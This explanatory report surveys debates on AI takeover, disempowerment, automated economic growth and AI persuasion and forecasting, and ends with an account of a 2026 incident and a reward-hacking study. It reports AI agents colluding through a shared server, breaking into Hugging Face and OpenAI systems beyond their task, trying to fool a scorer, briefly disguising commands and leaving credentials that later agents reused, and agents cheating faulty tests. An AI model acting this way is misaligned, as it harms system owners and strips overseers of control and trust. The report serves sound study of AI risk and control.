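A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so cutting transmission 18-fold would bring that to one or fewer, and outbreaks would stop growing. Buterin also expects software to become very hard to hack once programmers have AI that finds their bugs before release. To counter persuasion, he wants people, especially officials, to have their own AI that warns them when another AI is manipulating them.

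He doesn't expect humans to win cleanly, but an AI that already has a strong position might not attack if the attack had a good chance of going partly wrong. He admits that this depends on local police and defence forces staying out of the leading AI's control, their computers withstanding its attacks, and people still wanting to defend themselves.

Kokotajlo (2025), replying in the online discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, points out that nobody in the story knows how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The best AIs would design the filters and vaccines, and they could do it badly on purpose. Tom Davidson, another participant, thinks people might notice. The company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and human experts for another 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, that would be suspicious.

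Kokotajlo doubts that suspicion would be enough. He compares the situation to the public's position towards OpenAI today. If outside experts listed the ten best ways for the company to limit its own power, he expects it would be doing none of them, yet people would not agree that this proved bad intent. Lukas Finnveden replies that a whole company demanding defences from its AI has more leverage than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepts this, but he had imagined a few worried employees under managers who trusted the AI.

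Buterin's objection is strong against the sudden ending of *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier. The objection is weaker against the build-up to that ending, because good air filters would not stop a government from letting an AI run its arms factories. In a 2026 interview summarised in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that robot armies under a superintelligence's command would eventually hold the real hard power. Both men agree that there are alternatives to building one dominant AI and making sure it is aligned.

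### Machines that build machines

The world economy takes about twenty years to double, but some people argue that a robot economy could double in one. At present, a new factory needs more workers, and workers can't be manufactured. If AI-controlled robots can do the work, a group of factories can make everything the next group needs, including its workforce. People who expect this to happen call it an industrial explosion.

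Suppose an automated factory can make all the parts of another one in a year. If the owners use all the output to build more factories, they have two after a year, four after two years and over a thousand after ten. If they consume half the output, the number of factories grows by half each year and doubles in about 20 months.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) estimates how long the copying would take in practice. He uses American government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. He then applies John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy can grow when it reinvests its output. He gets a doubling time of about a year, or well under two years with construction delays. If people consume half the output, he gets 20 months, as in the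 simple example.

*AI 2027* makes a rougher argument, that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a bakery also produces its own weight in bread quickly, and bread can't be used to build another bakery. Binder's tables are much better evidence because they count the machine tools, power stations and chip factories that the copy would need.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the research group Forethought argues that if a robot soon earns back its price, its owner can buy another. It thinks the number of robots might double within months even if their earnings paid for all the new ones, and outside investors would add more. At the extreme, industry might eventually double as fast as fruit flies do, if people could build useful robots that copied themselves that quickly.

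The incentive to build robots could be strong. At Binder's prices, a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock saves about $5,000 a week and pays for itself in six weeks. That excludes repairs and the robot's AI chips, and the savings would shrink as robots drove down the price of labour. Still, the savings would cover a second robot long before factories could build it, so the speed of building is a better guide to growth than the return on investment.

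Binder's scenario requires AI that can do any remote job as well as a person at a competitive cost, but not superintelligence or new inventions. He says current systems are not close to doing that.

### Materials, energy and construction

The economy would take time to reach yearly doubling after such an AI arrived, because it now mostly makes things for consumers and the machine tools that could make robots are scarce. Binder expects total output to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and about two more to double again, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. This growth is noticeably slower than in *AI 2027*, but the planners there are superintelligent, unlike Binder's.

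Mining raw materials is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. But cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. An economy without fossil fuels would have to run on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, and Binder thinks its doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

Some tasks might still need people. If one task in 20 did, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that workers can retrain quickly enough, for example from accountant to electrician. Companies may also adopt AI slowly, but Binder thinks this would delay the explosion by only a few years.

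In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander explains why sceptics expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They think AI research will run short of computing power, and that regulations and factory building times will slow automation, so AI will improve and automate work gradually. *AI 2027* mainly disputes the shortage of computing power, arguing that better researchers can use the same chips more efficiently. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) also separates limits on AI research from limits on deployment. In its mathematical model, a lack of physical infrastructure can limit how much AI people deploy without stopping AI research from speeding itself up.

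*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives the most pessimistic numbers for robots. Moravec's paradox is that things people find easy, like picking up a cup, are often very hard for machines. In the paper's numerical example, available computing power grows about 22% a year. AI takes over mental work after 11.5 years but physical work only after 92, because physical work needs ten million times as much computing.

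During those 80 years, people's hands would hold everything back. If half of production is physical, the economy's growth rate is the average of the two halves. With computing power growing at 20% and human workers' productivity at 1%, for example, output would grow by

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1% = 10.5% a year.

The length of the wait depends almost entirely on how fast computing grows. In Genewein and colleagues' extrapolation, effective compute grows tenfold a year, so a ten-million-fold increase would take seven years rather than 80. The example still shows that an economy with excellent AI and poor robots could grow fast by today's standards, though not explosively.

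### Seven years or seventy

Suppose that AI-run companies produce 1% of the world's output and everyone else's output grows 3% a year. If the AI-run sector grows at a yearly rate *g*, it catches up with the rest after *t* years, when

0.01 × (1 + *g*)ᵗ = 0.99 × 1.03ᵗ,

which gives *t* = ln 99 ÷ ln((1 + *g*) ÷ 1.03).

| Yearly growth of the AI-run sector | Years until it overtakes the rest |
|---|---|
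| 10% | 70 |
| 18% | 34 |
| 30% | 20 |
| 41% (doubling every two years) | 14 |
| 100% (doubling every year) | 7 |

The sector's growth rate matters much more than its starting size. If the sector doubles yearly, starting at 0.1% of output instead of 1% adds only about three and a half years. Over 70 years, people could watch what happened and change the law many times, but in seven years most democracies would hold only one or two national elections.

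Economists disagree widely about how fast AI will make the economy grow. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several forecasts for whole economies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests growth of 30% a year or more by the end of this decade. In a scenario from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, growth climbs from 2% to 18% over 20 years. The lowest forecast has AI adding 1.25% to output over a decade, or 0.12% a year. Binder criticises a similar estimate for assuming that AI's abilities stay roughly at their 2023 level, which already looks like a bad assumption.

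### Robots and paid AI work in 2026

Google DeepMind makes Gemini Robotics, a family of models for controlling robots, and carmakers are testing humanoid robots in their factories. Suppose such a robot picked and packed car parts with 96% success. That failure rate is tolerable when a person is there to pick up dropped parts. In a factory with no people, a product that needed 50 such steps would get through all of them only about 13% of the time, unless the robots could correct their own mistakes.

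General-purpose language models can also control robots to some extent. According to Binder, they already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Other models, trained on recordings of people operating machines by remote control, can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. This is some evidence for his claim that an AI able to do remote work could also operate machinery, although these tasks are much simpler than building a power station.

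Freelance work on a computer is a more direct test of whether AI can do any remote job. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5% of projects. Binder writes that by August 2026 researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, but that his attempts to automate his own job had failed.

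His starting condition therefore does not hold yet. Physical work seems to be lagging behind programming, as the Moravec model predicts, but carmakers are trying out humanoid robots, which suggests they don't expect to wait 80 years for useful ones.

### Losing influence without a takeover

In *AI 2027*, a hostile AI steers people into handing over the economy. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence even if no AI tried to take it. They think companies, states and culture have served people reasonably well partly because all three needed people. People have influence through their votes and purchases, but also because their work is needed.

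Companies that need human workers and customers have to pay wages and make things people want. If AI does the work and most sales are to other AI-run companies, a company loses very little by ignoring people. Culture could also come to depend less on people. Until recently, a song or a political idea could spread only if people liked it enough to repeat it. AI systems can now produce and recommend both, and may become a large part of their audience.

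Binder makes the argument about states in more detail. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and he thinks this has helped keep governments accountable. Rulers who get their revenue from oil can ignore their people, and often do. If machines generated all the tax revenue and did all the fighting, every government could end up in that position.

These losses would reinforce one another. A rich AI-run company can spend more on lobbying and media, and the resulting laws may make it easier to replace more people with AI. People would lose their influence by handing over one decision after another, without an AI takeover.

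In Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that people would delegate to AI mainly because competition forces them to, rather than out of boredom. Students use AI for their assignments because other students do. A general who checks every decision may lose to one who lets the AI decide. Because the AI's advice keeps turning out well, deferring to it is sensible each time, and eventually the human's job is to click "yes, go ahead".

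Competition explains why people would hand over so much to AI, but not why they could never stop. Many countries banned child labour even though factories profited from it, and the bans worked because they applied to all competitors at once. A government could likewise require every company to have humans approve AI decisions. Such a rule would be much harder to enforce between countries, because nobody can impose it on both armies.

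### The slow chief executive

Aguirre also compares people in charge of very fast AI to a chief executive who thinks 50 times more slowly than everyone else at the company. If the executive takes a working day to consider a proposal, ten weeks of work go by for the staff. If the executive takes a week's holiday, nearly a year goes by. The staff may be perfectly loyal and write excellent summaries, but each summary is out of date before the executive has finished reading it. The staff have to act without approval or let competitors overtake the company.

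Nobody in this company has rebelled, and the executive still has the title. The comparison is a good argument that honest AI is not enough to keep people in charge of day-to-day decisions. It is a less convincing argument that people would lose control altogether, because owners and voters already control a great deal that they don't run.

People could control AI-run companies without the expertise to run them, by setting their aims, owning their profits and dismissing managers who misbehave. Airline shareholders can together replace the board even though few of them could fly a plane. Voters can remove a government without having read its budget, and a judge can order a chemical company to stop production without knowing any chemistry. People could also use other AI systems as auditors, which would make up for some of the difference in speed between humans and AI.

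Speed would remain a problem. If a company ran at 50 times human speed and its board met every two months, the company would do over eight years' worth of work between meetings. That may be fine if the board can undo the managers' decisions, but not if it can't, for example because the managers have moved the company's money abroad.

Dismissal also depends on other people carrying it out. After shareholders sack a chief executive, the bank stops accepting his signature and the guards stop letting him in. If AI systems run the bank and guard the door, the shareholders' decision takes effect only if those systems obey it. Owners, voters and courts can therefore keep control of AI that follows the law, but they would need some force of their own to control AI that doesn't.

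AI systems might have a selfish reason to respect human property rights. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, summarised an argument by an earlier guest, Guive Assadi, that AIs with different goals will have to trade with one another and will need something like property rights. If they killed obsolete humans and took their belongings, better AIs might later do the same to them. So they would keep the human system of property, provided it already included them. This incentive is less likely to protect humans if the leading AIs merge, as they do in *AI 2027*, or if they can agree on rules that protect only AIs.

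People could lose influence even if AIs fully respected their property. Suppose humans and AIs each own half of an automated economy. The AIs reinvest all their output and double their holdings every year, while people consume half of their output and increase their holdings by 50% a year. After ten years people are almost 58 times richer, but their share of the economy has fallen from 50% to about 5%. They have much more power-to, but the AIs could outbid them for anything both wanted.

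Voters could tax the AIs' share if their votes still counted. Norway's example suggests that their votes might. Its government gets a large income from oil, and Norwegians still vote governments out, probably because they had a working democracy long before they found oil. But Norwegian ministers still need Norwegians to staff the courts, the police and the oil platforms.

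## Capability is not power: the "AI as Normal Technology" argument

Norway's experience with oil suggests that good institutions can keep power in check. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are similarly hopeful about AI, arguing that capability becomes power only where people and institutions allow it.

*AI as Normal Technology* also calls electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. The essay rejects the picture of AI as something like a separate species. Its argument doesn't require AI to stop improving. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, but its follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, said that readers won over by the disappointment may have misunderstood the thesis.

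### How a clever machine could stay weak

The argument begins by separating capability from power, which people confuse when they talk about intelligence. Capability is how well a system does a task. Power is the ability to change one's surroundings, which is close to what Bales calls power-to. A brilliant surgeon locked in a cell is as capable as ever but has almost no power, while a mediocre health minister can close a hospital with a signature.

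Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that human power comes from tools and institutions, much as Grace argued about Bob and his drinks. Human brains have hardly changed in thousands of years, yet people can now cross an ocean in an afternoon. AI is also a tool, so people will have it too, and it will make them far more powerful than people without it. An AI's power should therefore be compared with that of people who use AI. *AI as Normal Technology* even calls the usual conception of "superintelligent" AI incoherent.

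*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply from 2026, objects that this makes the conclusion true by definition. If people always get credit for the AI they use, no improvement in AI can put them behind. The reply uses chess as an example. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one person and one program. For years these teams beat programs playing alone, but by about 2013 the person no longer helped. The objection is good, although a person who adds nothing to the play can still be in charge if the program plays on his behalf. Whether it does depends on its goals, so this step of the "normal technology" argument relies on the unstated assumption that AI does what its users want.

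Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method from building products with it and from the spread of those products, which they expect to take decades. In Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, language models are an example of an invention, and a code editor that uses one is a product. Early adoption is when individuals make simple apps with the editor, and people adapt what they do to the new technology only later.

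Electricity spread this way. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained the workers. Hospitals, courts and power companies have even more reason to adopt new technology slowly, because their mistakes can kill or ruin people.

This argument is strong for the economy as a whole but weaker for takeover, which doesn't require widespread adoption. An AI company or an army might hand a great deal over to AI in a year while others are still running trials. Researchers at the leading AI companies already leave most of their programming to AI.

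If capability and power are separate, people can work on keeping capable AI from gaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor propose auditing AI systems, limiting their permissions and building in fail-safes, and they expect such control to become a growing part of human work. These measures don't require proving beforehand that an AI has good goals. They think AI could gain decisive power only if people gave it the means or were careless with them.

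### Two predictions

Most of the argument is hard to test before anyone builds much more capable AI, but researchers can already check two of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions. They don't expect AI to do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the best possible performance at both tasks.

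Forecasting shows why a task might have such a limit. Forecasters often score a prediction by squaring the gap between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a candidate really has a 70% chance of winning, a perfect forecaster says 70% and still averages

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

Someone who says 60% averages 0.22. Knowing the odds perfectly improves the score by only 0.01, because most of the error comes from chance.

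But the 70% estimate for the election depends on what the forecaster knows, and somebody who had read every local poll might reasonably say 95%. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly argues that people can't tell from their own failures how random the world is. Human efforts to predict the shapes of proteins had levelled off at around 40% accuracy, which looked like the limit of the task until the AI system AlphaFold reached around 90%.

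### Forecasting is close to a tie

The latest comparison of people and AI comes from the forecasting website Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. A gap that small could easily be luck. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

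These bots are usually general models such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that leads them through a long research process, as Scott Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that one agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question, and that a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close, though he also works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

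In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone and seldom updated them.

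That objection matters here because the prediction was about trained people, particularly teams. Good Judgment also cited the professionals' large lead at Metaculus, but that lead has since nearly disappeared. Its best remaining example is a September 2025 interest-rate cut. Its forecasters gave the cut a 100% chance, while an AI system's forecast fluctuated below 90%. One case is weak evidence, since an event with a 90% chance usually happens too.

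There is also some evidence for a limit. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the ForecastBench questions from prediction markets, where each forecaster could see the current market price. None of the 527 forecasters, human and AI, reliably beat the price. Prices may already reflect nearly everything that anyone could know, or forecasters who see a price may stay too close to it.

In September, an AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). De Neufville had warned in August that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests, so the Metaculus team comparison is better evidence.

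The prediction holds so far, since a tie is not a meaningful lead. But the bots closed nearly the whole gap in about a year. If people really are near the limit, the bots should now nearly stop improving, so the next few tournaments will be much more informative than the last few. The prediction also covers only accuracy on a given question, not the number of questions answered. An AI as good as a professional team could answer ten thousand questions while the team answered fifty, which would be a considerable advantage for anyone planning a campaign.

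### Persuasion in a conversation

AI has done better at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first posted in June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The figures show how much further their opinions moved than those of a control group who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

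| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Even so, none of the human persuaders did better than the AI's average once the researchers allowed for chance.

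Much of the AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did just as well as the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted its effect, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. This suggests that the AI's advantage comes from making more arguments per minute, which coaching can't match, rather than from a special understanding of the human mind.

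In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a text conversation. The AI increased donations by 21p per person compared with a non-political chat, while professional canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for years increased them by 7p.

These experiments don't quite test the prediction. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and they give 21p to children's charities unasked. Nobody in the experiments handed over their savings or betrayed an employer. But the results do weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. If the best human persuaders were already near the limit, an AI could not have beaten them by this much. Defending the prediction would now require showing that self-interest creates a limit of its own. It may well do so, since people can feel a loss that they would never notice in a policy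 debate.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers could contact again, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. A fraudster needs a victim to agree only once, but an AI that needed lasting support would have to keep talking to people.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks to get accustomed to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation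 about the same policy.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the true effect could have been zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the hidden persuasion had a small but detectable effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

One reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up the policy. After five weeks it had done so with only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Even then, four in ten never saw the policy mentioned. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Participants whose earlier chats offered more chances to bring up the policy heard more of the arguments but didn't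 change their minds more.

The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, before it could fade. But even among people who'd had an opening within a day of the final survey, Velez and colleagues found that the hidden version had less than a third of the open conversation's effect. Users also rated the secretly persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

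This experiment doesn't test persuasion against people's interests either, but it is the best evidence yet for the wider distinction between capability and power. The same models were very persuasive in a separate survey experiment where the conversation was about basic income, but they had almost no effect in ordinary use because people wanted to talk about other things. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people. Survey experiments like these measure how well an AI can persuade people once it has their attention.

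An AI that wanted power might need the attention of only a few people. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* advises cabinet members and generals, so it can make its case at any time and at any length. The weak result for hidden persuasion is therefore much less reassuring about a trusted adviser than about an AI that tries to sway voters through small talk. However, officials have rivals, staff and other sources of advice, which the participants in a fourteen-minute text conversation did not.

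### Power that people hand over, and power they don't

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor often argue, as Aguirre does, that people will hand over power to AI because their competitors do. *AI as Normal Technology* answers that poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using, so businesses have their own reasons to keep it under control. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that companies in a race will tolerate errors if this makes them faster. It adds that the Pentagon asked Anthropic for unrestricted use of its leading model for all lawful purposes, so AI is already moving towards consequential decisions.

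The business argument is convincing when an AI's failures are visible. An airline will quickly restrict a booking agent that gives away free flights. But the argument is weak for an AI that does excellent work while pursuing its own aims, because there are no errors to notice and every good result is a reason to give the AI more responsibility.

Another reply is that a capable system may not need anyone's permission. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's observation that the most powerful people are not the cleverest, but points out that powerful people hire physicists, and that an AI could also hire people or other AIs. An AI that finds a security flaw can also give itself permissions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

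Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to calculate how much restrictions would slow down a very clever AI. In Luuk's model, an agent makes progress by choosing ideas to test, and a fraction *r* of the ideas would work. An agent with intelligence β picks a good idea in a share β of its attempts and guesses at random in the rest. Its chance of picking a good idea is

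β + (1 − β) × *r*.

If one idea in ten works, an agent with an intelligence of 0.9 picks a good one 91% of the time, and an agent with an intelligence of 0.1 picks one 19% of the time. The more intelligent agent therefore finds good ideas almost five times as fast. However rare good ideas become, its advantage cannot exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or nine times.

In simulations of purely digital work, the cleverer agent finished 8.6 times faster than the other. When some steps also needed slow authorisation, it finished 2.8 times faster. Both agents had to wait for the same approvals, and this wait took up a larger share of the cleverer agent's time because it wasted less time on bad ideas.

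The ceiling of nine comes from how Luuk sets up the model. Both agents choose from the same list of ideas, and neither can think of a new one or work out an answer without a test. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to do both. The result about authorisation is stronger, but the simulated agents always wait for approval. Luuk counts hacking as a way of gaining control and accepts that authorisation barriers are weaker in purely digital settings. The model therefore gives a good reason to build strong barriers, but it doesn't show that a capable AI couldn't get round them.

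### The position in November 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan restated their view with Rishi Bommasani on 10 November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now describe a position between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly, but still think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability.

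The original essay already compared AI to electricity, so calling AI transformative changes the emphasis more than the argument. Taking seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research is a bigger step. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan don't assume that such automation leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If that gap persists, an AI could be excellent at improving code but poor at strategy.

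"AI as Normal Technology" recommends reforming institutions and calls society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Greater resilience would help against many kinds of harm, including harm from people who misuse AI, as Buterin's air filters would. But building it takes time, and automated research may weaken the paper's case that society will have that time. A hospital needs new rules, training and perhaps laws before it can let AI treat patients, whereas an AI company can let AI run its experiments as soon as its managers agree.

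## What AI agents did in the 2026 Hugging Face break-in

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on people keeping capable AI from gaining power. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into the computers of two companies without anyone's permission. No real case has come closer to AI systems taking power for themselves, although these agents took far less than a takeover would need.

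The two main accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published one, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with a technical report. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after spending six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They took no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of its models, but OpenAI chose which dates they could study and could remove confidential details.

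### An impossible task

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, which proves that it got in. The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sealed-off virtual computer, and left some of its usual safeguards off to see what the models could do.

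ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks have no solution, because the specified flaw gives no way to reach the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Some agents had enough computing budget to keep trying for days.

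### The message board

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all fetched software from the same internal server. On 8 July a stuck agent worked out that it could leave notes there for others to read, and it asked for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

One agent became a sort of manager. It took over the notes of the agent that had started the board when that agent's budget was running out. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments. The agents developed rules about who could change shared files and a way to veto risky steps. After one accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

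Coordinators also persuaded agents to ruin their own chances in the test to get information for the others. One agent hesitated because it had a large budget left, then agreed, saying "Sacrifice rational". But the teamwork was often poor. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead.

### What the agents wanted

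Within hours, the agents found a way to work out the correct flag for any task. Submitting those flags would have earned them full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they got them. But some of the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. The agents therefore spent days trying to fool that check, and they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to look for clues about it.

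Wijk and colleagues used AI to sort the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Most gave more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
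| Helping other agents | 21 |

The researchers had no time to check the sorting in detail, but 97 out of 100 would remain a large majority even with a fair number of errors. The behavior of the 66 agents that sought infrastructure or login details fits instrumental convergence, since access helps with almost any task. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped considering their own tasks and collected access for the group instead. The group's purpose was still to beat a test, and neither account describes an agent that aimed to rule anyone.

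Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One carried on anyway, giving its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". Another stopped because nobody had authorised it to touch Hugging Face, but resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission. Some agents refused to take part. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, objecting that it would manipulate a real person.

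Wijk and colleagues found little sign that the agents were trying to hide from people. In about 7% of the records they studied, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another, but these were small tests of a way to fool the scorer. Three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

These findings about concealment are less certain than the counts of agents and messages. The records were so long that the researchers left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

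### What they reached, and how it ended

On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of login details for Hugging Face exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day agents combined these with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems and began running their own commands on its servers. More than 90% of the agents then active on the board joined in, and about 700 took part altogether. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the figure of about 700, though the company's own report gave no number.

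OpenAI says the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data. They went from access to a single server to administrator-level access in several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also got into OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator access to a group of research computers. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

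Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. By then, all eleven of the attack's main coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the agents stopped, but suspect that an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. One told the others that its login no longer worked, and another mistook the lockout for a busy server and decided to wait.

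Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know either. On 19 July an alert about odd activity in its own network prompted OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it linked that activity to the break-in. Its staff stopped the tests, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and later shut down the research model.

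### How far this was from a takeover

The agents gained what Bales calls power-to. They could read files, run programs and change settings that OpenAI had never meant them to reach, and they worked together in large groups, as Karnofsky's argument from numbers requires. But they gained almost no power over people. As far as the two accounts show, nobody at either company took orders from them, knowingly or not.

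Neither account describes agents controlling robots, factories or weapons. The agents depended completely on OpenAI's chips and electricity. They ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, but neither account describes a model copying itself there, so the agents were gone when their runs at OpenAI ended. They could not keep themselves running for a week, so they were far from meeting RAND's condition of running without human maintainers.

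The agents did not resist people for long either, but the keys and code they left on the internal server outlasted them. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found these and used them to regain administrator access. People can end an agent's run in a moment, but finding everything it has left behind takes longer, and OpenAI had to rebuild the whole group of research computers.

### Cheating as a habit

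The Hugging Face agents planned together, but bad conduct can also spread through a group without any plan. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was faulty and failed correct code. An agent could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade, but it could also submit honest work and fail, or report the fault.

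Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could see what their teammates had submitted. Of those that saw a cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

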